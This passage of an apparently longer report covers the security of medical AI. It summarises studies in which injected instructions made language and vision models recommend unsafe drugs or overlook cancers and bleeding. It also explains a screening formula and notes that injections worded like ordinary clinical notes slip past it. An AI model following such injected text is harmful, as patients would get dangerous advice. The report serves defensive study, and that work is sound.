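Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and three small commercial models. They ran each of 12 scenarios three times per model without injected instructions and three times with instructions that promoted an unsuitable treatment, such as an opioid for a tension headache. The models gave unsafe recommendations in 102 of the 108 conversations with injected instructions and in 4 of the 108 without them. When given the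 injected instructions, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash-lite gave unsafe advice every time, and Claude-3-haiku did so in 30 of 36 conversations. In 75 of the 108 conversations with injected instructions, the attack still affected the advice later on, after the patient had asked about safety.

Claude-3-haiku refused all three times when the injected instructions promoted thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy. In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tried a refined attack with the same aim five times on each of three flagship models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide all five times and Claude 4.5 Sonnet four times. None recommended it without the attack. These fifteen attempts at one scenario show that the attack can work on such models but give only a rough idea of how often. The simulation also had no clinician who might have stopped the prescription.

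Two other studies tested models that read images. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers in 594 attempts to make models overlook the cancer. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, used 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies. They gave models eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding or a gauze sponge inside the patient, and added text that contradicted the right answer. The surgical figures in the table are for the longest-lasting visual attack.

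| Model | Material | Wrong without attack | Wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Cancer images | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cancer images | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | Cancer images | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | Cancer images | 41% | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Surgical video | 26% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Surgical video | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | Surgical video | 35% | 76% |
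| Qwen 2.5-VL | Surgical video | 30% | 84% |

All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones. The surgical error rates without an attack are probably too low, because in most of the detection tasks every clip contained the thing the model had to find. A model that always answered "yes" would have made no mistakes on those tasks.

A separate test on bleeding avoids this problem because Zhang and colleagues added ten clips without bleeding. On these clips, a false report of bleeding lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 90% to 67% and that of Qwen 2.5-VL from 70% to 3%. On clips with bleeding, a false report that there was none lowered Gemini's accuracy from 100% to 77% and Qwen's from 100% to 42%. Less conspicuous text also misled some of the models, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a surgical team watching the screen is not a sufficient safeguard.

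### Separating, screening and vetting text

The simplest defence is to tell the model how to behave. Clusmann and colleagues added instructions to answer ethically, which reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not protect the other three models. They also had a second copy of the model check for malicious content and correct the first answer. This failed for the same three models, perhaps because the second copy read the same injected text.

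Asking models for intermediate steps gave mixed results. When Zhang and colleagues had them describe the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before deciding whether there was bleeding, accuracy under attack rose from 42% to 67% for Qwen 2.5-VL but fell from 50% to 37% for GPT-o4-mini-high.

A stricter approach enforces the separation in software. If a clinician asks an assistant to summarise a referral letter and save the summary, the software fixes the steps from that request alone, before any model reads the letter. A sentence in the letter therefore can't add a step that fetches another patient's record. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) describes one such system, CaMeL, which solved most tasks on a general benchmark with provable security but lost some usefulness. The letter could still make the summary wrong, because the model has to use the letter's contents.

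Input screening looks for injected instructions before the model sees them. Kearns tested a filter that calculates

risk = 0.65 × similarity + 0.35 × unusualness + keywords.

The similarity score measures how closely the text resembles known injections, and the unusualness score measures how much it differs from normal requests. The keyword score rises with each category of suspicious words that the text contains. The filter rejects text with a risk of at least 0.70, and logs text between 0.40 and 0.70 but lets it through. A note that scores 0.5 for similarity, 0.6 for unusualness and 0.2 for keywords has a risk of 0.735, so the filter rejects it. Without the suspicious keywords, its risk would be 0.535 and it would reach the model. An instruction that reads like an ordinary clinical note is therefore hard for this filter to catch.

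Stricter filters also block legitimate work. Clusmann and colleagues could not test Gemini 1.5 because its safeguards blocked all radiology images. Qwen 2.5-VL withheld 7% of its answers in the surgical study, yet was among the models that injection misled most. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking each frame for embedded text, but a filter can't reject every image with text because surgical displays and radiographs often carry text that clinicians need.

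Hospitals can also control which documents a model retrieves. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking the provenance of retrieved content and isolating it from other systems, but doesn't measure how well this works. A hospital could restrict its guideline library to approved publishers and record every change, but staff would have to replace outdated guidelines. It can't restrict patient records in the same way, because they include referral letters and test results from outside the hospital.

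### Limiting what a model can reach

Kearns measured several defences together in an application that writes medical reports. The application uses agents, which are language models that can call other software, known as tools. For Covid-19 cases, the tools include an image classifier and a search for similar chest radiographs.

In the original design, one agent had every tool, and the application assembled the agent's instructions from data that users could alter on their own devices. The redesign divided the work among four agents and gave each one only the records and tools it needed. The hospital's server assembled the instructions, and each agent started with no history of earlier conversations. Software screened requests, blocked unlisted tools and checked for unauthorised tool use.

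Kearns ran 40 attack scenarios on both designs with each of five small commercial models, using invented patient records. Attacks through retrieved records succeeded 31% of the time against the original and 10% against the redesign. Attacks through the text fields of a patient's record succeeded 42% and 25% of the time, respectively. How much the redesign helped depended heavily on the attacker's goal.

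| Aim of the attack | Trials per design | Success, original | Success, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the Covid-19 result, through retrieved records | 50 | 48% | 20% |
| Change the Covid-19 result, through clinical text fields | 30 | 77% | 73% |
| Reveal data or hidden instructions | 70 | 13% | 4% |
| Misuse tools | 25 | 28% | 0% |
| Replace the report | 25 | 40% | 0% |

Seven attempts to obtain a patient's record succeeded on the original system and none on the redesigned one. But of the 35 attacks that still worked on the redesigned system, 32 changed the reported Covid-19 result. The agent that writes the report has to read the clinical text, so restricting its access to other records and tools doesn't stop that text from misleading it.

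Only some of the improvement can be credited to particular measures. The redesign stopped 43 attacks that had worked on the original, although five that had previously failed now succeeded. The list of permitted tools stopped six of the 43, and in each case the model had tried to make the forbidden call. Screening stopped at most six more. The other 31 may have failed because of dividing up the data, assembling instructions on the server or the remaining checks, or by chance, since Kearns ran each scenario only once per model and design. Assembling instructions on the server also closed a third route of attack, tampering with requests from a user's device, which had succeeded 59% of the time.

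With the redesign, a typical ordinary report took 7 to 22 seconds longer, depending on the model, and a Covid-19 report took 5 to 72 seconds longer. The cost per report ranged from 6% lower to 20% higher, except for one model whose Covid-19 reports became 51% more expensive. The filter rejected no legitimate requests in the accuracy test, and the share of reports that were complete and correct rose from 72.5% to 86.5%.

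A hospital that started with a better design would probably gain less from these defences, because the original design was unusually exposed. Kearns wrote the filter, designed the attacks and judged the results alone, and did not test attacks tailored to the finished defences. None of these controls help when clinicians paste patient notes into consumer chatbots outside the hospital's systems.

Kearns proposes an untested way to protect the diagnosis itself. After the language model finishes writing the report, ordinary software would copy in the image classifier's result and flag any sentence that contradicts it.

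These experiments also did not measure how well human confirmation of orders works as a safeguard. Clusmann and colleagues recommend it for critical decisions, but a clinician who sees only a convincing altered report has little reason to object. The clinician would need to see the original image or laboratory result beside the proposed order. Conventional prescribing software could also check the order against the patient's allergies and pregnancy status without using a language model. Confirming 200 orders a day at 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes.

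### Memorised notes and records

A model trained on patient notes can reproduce them, even for someone with no access to the records. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested this by training a nine-billion-parameter model on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 patients of American family doctors. They gave the model different amounts of information about a patient, asked it to write a note and looked for runs of at least 30 tokens that also appeared in that patient's real notes.

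When the model had only facts that an acquaintance might know, such as age and occupation, copied passages made up 4.8% of the text. When it had appointment details like those in a reminder, 95.9% of its outputs contained at least one copied passage. Those outputs drew on an average of 2.8 of the patient's notes, although the details concerned a single visit.

Copied text doesn't always reveal private information. With the appointment details, 36% of the copied tokens came from templates, such as standard lists of symptoms the patient didn't have. A model can also reveal a diagnosis in new words, or predict it correctly from a patient's age and sex without memorising anything. Ronaghi and colleagues therefore used another language model to check the outputs for six sensitive diagnoses, and compared patients in the training data with similar patients outside it. The AUC in the table measures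 how well the outputs distinguished patients who had a diagnosis from those who didn't.

| What the attacker knows | Average AUC, patients in training data | Difference from similar patients outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Public facts and name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Public facts, name and medicines | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Appointment details | 0.74 | 0.22 |

With appointment details, the AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. These figures cover only outputs that mentioned the diagnosis, on average about a third of outputs for these two conditions. When the model attributed an abortion to a patient, it was right 98% of the time, but half of the patients in that test had had one. If the share were 8%, as in the training data, the same error rates would make it right about 80% of the time.

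The training notes still contained names and dates of birth, so the results may overstate the risk for hospitals that remove identifiers first. Removing names would make it harder to ask the model about a particular person. But software misses some identifiers, and Ronaghi and colleagues point out that occupation, location, family relationships and medical history can still identify someone. Models trained on sequences of diagnosis and treatment codes have the same problem. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) notes that an unusual combination of events can be distinctive without a name.

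Tests on coded records also have to distinguish memorized patient data from general medical knowledge. If a model continues a diabetic patient's history with metformin, it may simply have learned how doctors usually treat diabetes. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) proposes six tests for such models, two of which assess the risk to individual patients and help make this distinction.

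Duplicates increase the risk because models are more likely to memorise text they see repeatedly, and doctors often copy parts of an old note into a new one. Among the copied passages that were revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes. Removing the repeats before training should help, although Ronaghi and colleagues did not measure by how much. The other 62.5% were not repeated across notes, and removing repeats would not remove a diagnosis that doctors worded differently at each visit.

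DP-SGD could limit memorisation if its guarantee covered all of a patient's notes together (14 on average) rather than each note separately. A hospital could instead leave patient notes out of training and give the model a record only when a clinician asks about that patient. The notes would then stay under the hospital's normal access controls, but any instructions hidden in them would still reach the model.

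## Tests against informed attackers and of combined defences

Most of the laboratory results so far come from standard attacks, which researchers designed without any particular defence in mind. A defence that stops all of them may still fail completely against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works.

### How a weak defence passes a standard test

The filter that rounds grey levels to the nearest multiple of 16 shows how this can happen. It turns levels 129, 130 and 131 all into 128, so making a pixel at 130 slightly brighter or darker leaves the model's error unchanged. PGD then has no direction to follow and fails to find larger changes that could still cause errors, so the filtered model gets a high robust accuracy. For example, raising the pixel by 7 levels would change its filtered value to 144, and the model might misread an image altered this way.

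In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed that their defences resisted attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on obscuring the signal that attacks follow. Adaptive attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the developers' own limits on alterations. The six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy. Adversarial training, which didn't rely on obscuring the signal, kept 47% on CIFAR-10.

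The individual defences are now obsolete, and later adaptive attacks have broken many more, including the 13 defences and most of the input filters mentioned earlier.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs that an attack is too weak to test a defence:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attacker who can't see the model's parameters does better than one who can.
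- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change.
- Random changes fool the model where the attack does not.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

These checks could settle the doubt about the undefended mammogram model that stayed above 50% accuracy under fairly strong attacks. If its accuracy stayed above 50% even when the attacker could change every pixel without limit, the attack would be flawed.

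Developers then began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case, focusing on defences that add random noise inside the network. Purification also adds random noise, though to the image, so its early lead over adversarial training deserves similar caution.

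### The evidence behind backdoor defences

Tests of backdoor defences have the same weakness and several others. In November 2025, Abad, Krček and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on these defences in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"). Nearly all the papers came from nine leading conferences on security and artificial intelligence between 2018 and 2025.

Only about 58% of the defences had been tested against an adaptive attacker. More than 73% of the evaluations relied on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while about 20% used the larger ImageNet. Most evaluations used attacks with visible triggers and wrong labels, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dated from 2021. Only about 5% of the papers reported how long the defence took to run. Fewer than half reported the model's accuracy on clean data, so a defence that ruined the model could look like a success.

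Abad and colleagues then ran their own tests of 15 defences (16 according to their abstract) against five attacks. They used four network designs, three image collections and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, and also ran each defence with no attack. The 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing. The table shows average results for three of the defences when 1% of the training images were poisoned.

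| Defence | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, backdoor success | ImageNet, clean accuracy | ImageNet, backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 57.9% | 63.5% | 16.0% | 84.6% |
| Neural attention distillation | 64.5% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Meta-Sift | 12.3% | 22.7% | 70.8% | 0.2% |

Without an attack or a defence, the four networks were 72% to 91% accurate on CIFAR-100 and 58% to 82% on ImageNet. Neural attention distillation, which retrains a suspect network with guidance from a cleaner copy, was among the best defences on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it left networks with 0.1% accuracy, the same as giving every photograph the same label. Meta-Sift, which looks for a clean subset of the training data, was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet, but it nearly destroyed accuracy on CIFAR-100. A hospital therefore can't assume that a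 defence that works on photographs, even difficult ones, will work on radiographs.

The spectral result matters most because spectral signatures separated poisoned radiographs from clean ones fairly well in Tamang's tests, although those tests used an obvious trigger and tiny images. Abad and colleagues used the default settings for every defence, which they admit may understate how well some could do. But a hospital that doesn't know whether its data contains a backdoor has little basis for choosing better settings.

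Results also varied by chance. Across ten repeats of one CIFAR-100 experiment, clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but the attack's success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of them. A single run can therefore make a defence look much better or worse than it is.

None of these experiments used medical data. Abad and colleagues included MNIST partly because its images, like many medical images, are greyscale, but handwritten digits otherwise have little in common with chest radiographs.

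A sound evaluation, by the guidelines that Abad and colleagues propose, now includes:

- an adaptive attack by someone who knows how the defence works
- older and newer attacks, with visible and hidden triggers and with correct and incorrect labels
- easy and difficult datasets, and more than one family of networks
- clean accuracy and attack success, each with and without the defence
- the defence's effect on a model that nobody has attacked
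- the same effort spent on tuning every defence in the comparison
- repeated runs, with the average and the spread
- running time with and without the defence on the same hardware

Few of the medical studies described earlier would meet this standard. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Kearns, for example, tested an adaptive attack.

### Auditing privacy for the worst case

An audit of a privacy defence attacks the finished model and measures how much it leaks. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes an absurd defence that would pass the usual audit. The defence publishes whether one particular person is in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. In an audit with 50,000 members, exposing that person raises the share of members an attacker identifies by only 1 in 50,000. Adding more people to the audit lowers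 the measured leakage further, even though that person is still exposed.

Ordinary models have a milder form of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues attacked models trained on CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of the training photographs overall, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed photograph. Knolle and colleagues later found a similar gap between average and individual exposure in clinical data.

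Measuring one record this precisely requires thousands of models trained without it, because a false-positive rate of 0.1% means one error in 1,000 attempts and the auditor needs to see at least a few errors. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models for this part of the study. Their other method needs less computation. It uses canaries, records that the auditor designs to be as easy to expose as the most vulnerable real one. For an ordinary classifier, photographs with random wrong labels work well, because a model can learn such a label only by memorising it.

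The method puts each of 500 canaries into the training data of 32 of 64 models. This gives 32,000 attempts, 16,000 of them on models trained without the canary, so a 0.1% false-positive rate corresponds to 16 errors. The result closely matched the exposure of the most vulnerable photograph. Using the 500 most exposed real photographs instead would have given a success rate of only 63%, because exposure falls quickly after the first few.

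The attack used in a test also has to suit the defence. Some defences distort the model's confidence scores but leave its answer unchanged, so an attacker who uses only the answer is unaffected. Others first train the model on images without their labels, which makes a mislabelled image a poor canary (a record planted to test for leakage). The auditor might use unusual images instead.

Aerni and colleagues applied such audits to five defences that offer no mathematical guarantee. One trains the final model only on synthetic images, which in theory keeps private records out of its training data. The audits revealed about ten times as much leakage as standard evaluations had suggested. All the models were at least 88% accurate, but none of the five defences could compete with a version of DP-SGD that used so little noise that its guarantee was meaningless. Developers had previously compared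 such defences with far less accurate versions of DP-SGD, which made their own methods look better.

This supports using DP-SGD even where a hospital can't tolerate the noise needed for a useful guarantee, as Ziller and colleagues recommend for preventing image reconstruction. However, the evidence comes only from CIFAR-10, and an audit can only show the minimum a model leaks, so better attacks may reveal more.

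A worst-case audit would require a lot of computing from the ten hospitals. If training the pneumonia detector takes two days, training 64 models would take 128 days on one machine. The hospitals would also have to discard those models afterwards, because the models would have learned deliberately wrong diagnoses from the canaries.

### Combining defences

The ten hospitals face altered images, poisoning and leakage together, so they would need several defences at once. Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, built software that runs defences in combination and measures how each one affects the others. They surveyed 35 defences but could include only 11. Of the 24 left out, 11 had no public code, four handled only tabular data, and others wouldn't run or were incompatible with the rest.

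The 11 defences produced more than 700 combinations, all tested on CIFAR-10 with one small network. Sharma and colleagues compared 15 pairs with earlier research and found that eight conflicted, meaning at least one measure of performance got worse by more than a set threshold. Five involved ways of proving who owns a model or explaining its answers. The table lists the other three, along with four pairs that worked together.

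| First defence | Second defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Pruning to remove backdoors | Conflict |
| Adversarial training | Differential privacy | Conflict |
| DP-SGD | Cleaning altered images | Conflict |
| DP-SGD | Removing outliers before training | No conflict |
| DP-SGD | Pruning to remove backdoors | No conflict |
| Adversarial training | Removing outliers before training | Both measures improved |
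| Adversarial training | Cleaning altered images | Robust accuracy improved |

A hospital that wants protection against both altered images and poisoning might therefore do better to filter its training data than to prune the finished model. But Sharma and colleagues don't give the size of the loss from each conflict. They only class changes above 2% as moderate and those above 5% as severe. They also treat differences of up to 3% as normal variation when checking whether a defence reproduces its published results, so some of the moderate conflicts could be due to chance.

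The order of defences can also matter. Some developers mark a model as their own by training it to give a secret answer when a chosen pattern is present. This watermark is in effect a harmless backdoor, so pruning that removes backdoors can remove it too. When Sharma and colleagues combined watermarking and outlier removal with certain later defences, the results were better if outlier removal came first, probably because the filter then could not discard the marked images.

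Researchers can't reliably predict whether defences will conflict without testing them together. Sharma and colleagues describe earlier researchers who predicted that adversarial training and backdoor removal would work together, but whose own experiments showed that they didn't. Defences applied before or during training affected other defences in more than 95% of combinations, sometimes for the better. The hospitals would have to test the exact combination of defences they planned to use.

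### Robustness, privacy and poisoning

Adversarial training can increase membership leakage. It requires a model to correctly classify every slightly altered version of each training image, as well as the image itself, which may take more memorising when the image is unusual. Sharma and colleagues cite a related explanation by Strobel and Shokri, who argue that adversarial training moves the boundaries between classes in a way that membership inference can exploit.

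A small change in confidence can make a large difference to an attacker. In the earlier example of a typical radiograph, models trained on it were 90% confident and others 89%, which gave an attack AUC of 0.56. If adversarial training lowered the other models' confidence to 85% but left that of the models trained on the radiograph at 90%, the AUC would rise to 0.74. But leakage doesn't necessarily increase with every kind of robustness. When Sharma and colleagues combined image cleaning with differential privacy applied at deployment, robust accuracy fell but the success of membership inference didn't change.

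Adding DP-SGD to adversarial training would limit the leakage. The search for the worst alteration uses only one patient's image and the current model, so the software can still clip that patient's gradient afterwards, and the privacy guarantee holds. The combination lowers accuracy, because altered images tend to produce larger errors and longer gradients. Clipping therefore removes more of their training signal, while the noise stays the same size. Sharma and colleagues found a conflict even at ε = 50, a privacy budget that guarantees almost nothing. A useful budget would need more noise, which would probably make the conflict worse.

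DP-SGD also gives some protection against poisoning, because it limits how much any one record can influence the model. Suppose that training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a model with a particular error. At ε = 1, one poisoned record can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, and three can raise it to at most 20%. With five, the calculated limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer constrains the attacker. The guarantee therefore covers a few careless or malicious entries but not 250 poisoned images.

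Clipping and noise may still weaken a larger attack, but they don't reliably stop it. In the example with 100,000 radiographs, batches of 1,000 and σ = 4, a batch contains an average of 2.5 of the 250 poisoned images. On average, these can push the model by at most 2.5C per step, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 4C. Over 10,000 steps, however, a constant push of 2.5C adds up to 25,000C, while the noise partly cancels out and its standard deviation grows to only about 400C. In practice, the push would shrink as the model learned the backdoor, but by then the attack would have worked.

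### Secure aggregation and robust aggregation

In federated learning, protecting hospitals' privacy makes it harder to detect a compromised one. In the earlier example, nine hospitals send 0.10 for one parameter and a compromised hospital sends 5.0. The median protects the model only because the coordinator sees the separate values. With secure aggregation, the coordinator sees only the total, 5.9. Ten honest hospitals sending 0.59 each would produce the same total, so the coordinator cannot detect the attack from the total alone.

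One compromise is to average the updates in groups, as described earlier, but with secure aggregation inside each group. If the hospitals form five pairs, the coordinator sees four averages of 0.10 and one of 2.55, and the median is still 0.10. Larger groups hide each hospital's update better but leave the coordinator with fewer values to compare.

| Groups | Hospitals in each group | Corrupt hospitals the median can withstand | Group members who must help the coordinator expose another |
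|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4 | None needed |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 or 4 | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Three groups may be the best balance for ten hospitals that expect at most one attacker, but the coordinator still sees each group's average, which covers only three or four hospitals' updates. Taking the median can also discard the contributions of honest hospitals that share a group with an attacker.

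Changing the groups every round would spread that loss but weaken the secrecy. Suppose three hospitals' values stay at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 between rounds. If the coordinator sees the totals for the first and second (0.7), the second and third (0.6), and the first and third (0.3) in successive rounds, it can calculate the first hospital's value as (0.7 + 0.3 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2. Real updates change between rounds, so the coordinator would get only an estimate. Fixed groups avoid this problem, but the same honest hospitals may lose their influence in every round.

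Another compromise keeps all ten updates hidden but requires each hospital to prove that its update is within an agreed size. The hospital can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that doesn't reveal the update. If updates must be between -0.2 and 0.2, the compromised hospital can't send 5.0. It can only move the mean from the honest 0.10 to a value between 0.07 and 0.11.

The limit doesn't stop an attacker who makes a small change in every round, and an update that plants a backdoor may stay within it. Tightening the limit leaves attackers less room but also excludes updates from honest hospitals with unusual patients, as taking the median can. Producing and checking the proofs adds computation that grows with the number of parameters, and every hospital has to run the cryptographic software correctly.

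Size limits are especially useful when hospitals combine secure aggregation with DP-SGD. Each hospital clips its own patients' gradients, so a compromised hospital can skip the clipping without the coordinator noticing. DP-SGD then no longer protects against poisoning unless the hospital has to prove that its whole update is within a size limit. Skipping the noise does less harm, since the total noise falls by only about 5% if one hospital in ten leaves out its share. The hospitals can make up for this by each adding slightly more.

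## Monitoring, retraining and running costs in working systems

Developers build most defences into a model before release, but patients and scanners change afterwards, and attackers can study the model for as long as it stays in use. The ten hospitals would therefore also need controls around the model and people to run those controls.

### Controls on inputs and access

Software can reject images with the wrong dimensions, orientation or number of grey levels before they reach the model. This check is useful even if nobody attacks the hospital. Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues (2026), in *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP*, describe a processing fault that fed sideways radiographs to a model. Every performance measure fell, but the software reported no error. FLIP is an open-source platform for federated learning, and its developers now test the image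 processing in their example applications automatically after every change.

An altered image can have a normal format, so the hospital also needs to check where it came from. A fingerprint computed at capture is useless if the attacker can replace it along with the image, so the scanner can sign the fingerprint with a secret key that never leaves the device. Older scanners may not be able to do this. Legitimate processing such as compression also changes the file, so every approved step has to sign its own output.

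Individual log-ins link each query to a person or program and let the hospital separate permission to use the model from permission to change it. In FLIP's latest version, administrators of the central hub can't approve a project on a hospital's behalf. Each hospital's computers also start every connection to the hub, so the hospital doesn't have to let outside connections through its firewall.

Query limits mainly slow attackers down. If an attack needs 1,000 queries and a stolen account allows 100 a day, the attack takes ten days. The search for an adversarial input usually involves submitting many near-copies of one image. Clinicians rarely do this, so the software could count near-copies from each account. Someone who already has a copy of the model can avoid both measures, and in the example all ten hospitals have one.

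The log should record the account, the time, the model version, the image's fingerprint and the model's output. Without the version number, staff can't work out later which patients a faulty model affected. The log contains patient information, so it needs protection too.

### How many alarms are false

Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 images a day with a detector that flags 98% of altered images (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 2% of unaltered ones. If attackers alter one image in 10,000, an altered image arrives about every ten days. The detector catches nearly all of these, but it also raises about 20 false alarms a day, or roughly 200 for each attack caught. If each alarm takes two minutes to review, staff spend nearly seven hours on reviews per attack caught, and they may be used to dismissing alarms by the time a real one appears.

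| Situation | False alarms a day | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 20 | 204 |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 20 | 200 |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.2% | 2 | 20 |
| Sensitivity 80%, false-positive rate 0.1% | 1 | 12 |
| Hospital screens only the 50 images a day that support insurance claims, and all attacks are among them | 1 | 10 |
| Attackers alter only one image in a million | 20 | About 20,000 |

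Catching the last 2% of attacks hardly changes the workload, but lowering the false-positive rate reduces it greatly, even if the detector misses more attacks. Screening only the images that someone has a reason to alter works just as well, if the hospital has guessed the motive correctly.

Staff can also group alarms by source. A clinic that sends 100 unaltered images should set off about two alarms. If the alarms were independent, ten or more would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 such batches. But a clinic with an unusual scanner could set off alarms on most of its images, so a cluster of alarms justifies an investigation but doesn't prove an attack.

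### Telling drift from attack

If the share of radiographs that a model labels as pneumonia rises from 10% to 14% in March, the cause could be a flu outbreak, a new scanner or billing fraud. A chart of the model's outputs would look the same in all three cases.

Measuring accuracy takes longer because staff have to wait for confirmed diagnoses. They need about 900 confirmed cases to tell whether a drop from 90% to 88% is more than chance, which takes 18 days if doctors confirm 50 cases a day. An attack on one image in 10,000 lowers accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, so staff would never detect it this way.

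Several checks can help to separate the causes.

| Check | More likely drift | More likely attack |
|---|---|---|
| Run stored reference images through the current model | Answers match the recorded ones | Answers changed without a planned update |
| Run new images through the previous version too | Both versions' results shift | Only the retrained version's results shift |
| Break the change down by source | It affects a whole scanner, site or season | It affects selected claims, patients or accounts |
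| Compare the start date with maintenance records | It began with a recorded change | No recorded change explains it |
| Compare image fingerprints with those from capture | They match | They differ |

None of these checks is conclusive. A backdoored model can pass the reference test as easily as it passes validation, and an altered image may cause errors in both versions of the model. Retraining can also change a model's answers for good reasons, so a difference between versions does not prove tampering. An insider could time an attack to coincide with the installation of a new scanner, so that staff attribute the changes to the scanner.

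Staff may mistake an attack for a problem they already expect. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical poisoned model that misses cancers in particular demographic groups. Hospitals might attribute the missed cancers to existing inequalities in care. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that poisoning commonly takes 6 to 12 months to detect, based on expert judgement rather than measurements of real attacks.

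### Disagreement among models

Running several models on the same patient could reveal a fault in one of them. MEDLEY, a proposed system that does this, began as a way to show clinicians a range of opinions. *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2025) demonstrated it with more than 30 language models and 12 invented cases. The software kept all the diagnoses and sorted them into those given by at least 30% of the models, by 10% to 29%, and by fewer than 10%. Agreement ranged from 48% to 95% across the cases.

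Abtahi and colleagues (2026) propose using MEDLEY to warn of poisoning. For a pneumonia detector, the hospital would run the current version, the two before it and models from other vendors. It would first measure how often they normally disagree, then look for unusual changes. A sudden rise in disagreement about one demographic group, or disagreement concentrated around one kind of decision, would be suspicious. If one vendor's model disagreed with the rest, staff would investigate that model. If all the current models agreed with each other but differed from the older versions, medical practice or the patients had probably changed.

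Suppose the models normally disagree on 4% of 1,000 images a day, or 40 images. An attack on one image in 10,000 adds at most one disagreement every ten days, which is too few to notice. A backdoor triggered by a patient characteristic would be easier to detect. If 50 patients a day belong to the targeted group, the models normally disagree on two of them, and a rise to 15 would stand out within days.

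In the 2025 demonstration, the models agreed least on rare and region-specific conditions, so patients with those conditions could cause many of the alarms triggered by disagreement. Models from different vendors may also share a fault if they started from the same downloaded network. Abtahi and colleagues describe all their proposed configurations as unvalidated and say that nobody has assessed their computing cost or clinical feasibility. The number of alerts and the false-positive rate are also unknown. A hospital could cheaply keep its previous model running and record where it disagrees with the current one, but it shouldn't yet rely on these disagreements to detect an attack.

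### Withdrawing and restoring a model

An alarm is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, who heads the US device-testing nonprofit ECRI, urged hospitals to decide, before they start using a device, who can take it offline. One person may be able to override a single result, while others decide whether to suspend the model across a department and when to bring it back. Hospitals can run drills to check whether the plan works at night or when the responsible person is away.

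To roll back a model, the hospital needs the old parameters, the matching image-processing software and the threshold above which a score counts as pneumonia. Staff should restore the old version on a test system and confirm that it gives the recorded answers for the reference images.

Going back to an older version of the model isn't always safe. If poisoned images entered the archive three years ago, the last two annual releases may contain the same backdoor. An older version is also less suited to current scanners and patients. The hospital therefore also needs a plan for working without the model.

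After a rollback, staff have to find the patients whom the faulty model may have harmed. If that model processed 1,000 images a day for 60 days, staff could run all 60,000 through the restored version and review those on which the two versions disagree. If the versions disagree on 4%, staff would have 2,400 images to review, which would take 80 hours at two minutes each. This check would miss cases in which both versions made the same mistake.

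Federated learning makes rollback harder because every hospital has its own copy of the model. Gorkhali and Shrestha (2026), in *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare*, list rollback, monitoring and debugging among the operational problems that decentralised training creates. A hospital that misses the notice to roll back will keep using the faulty version. A hospital that rents a language model from an outside company may not have an old version to restore. A discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

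### Federated networks in real hospitals

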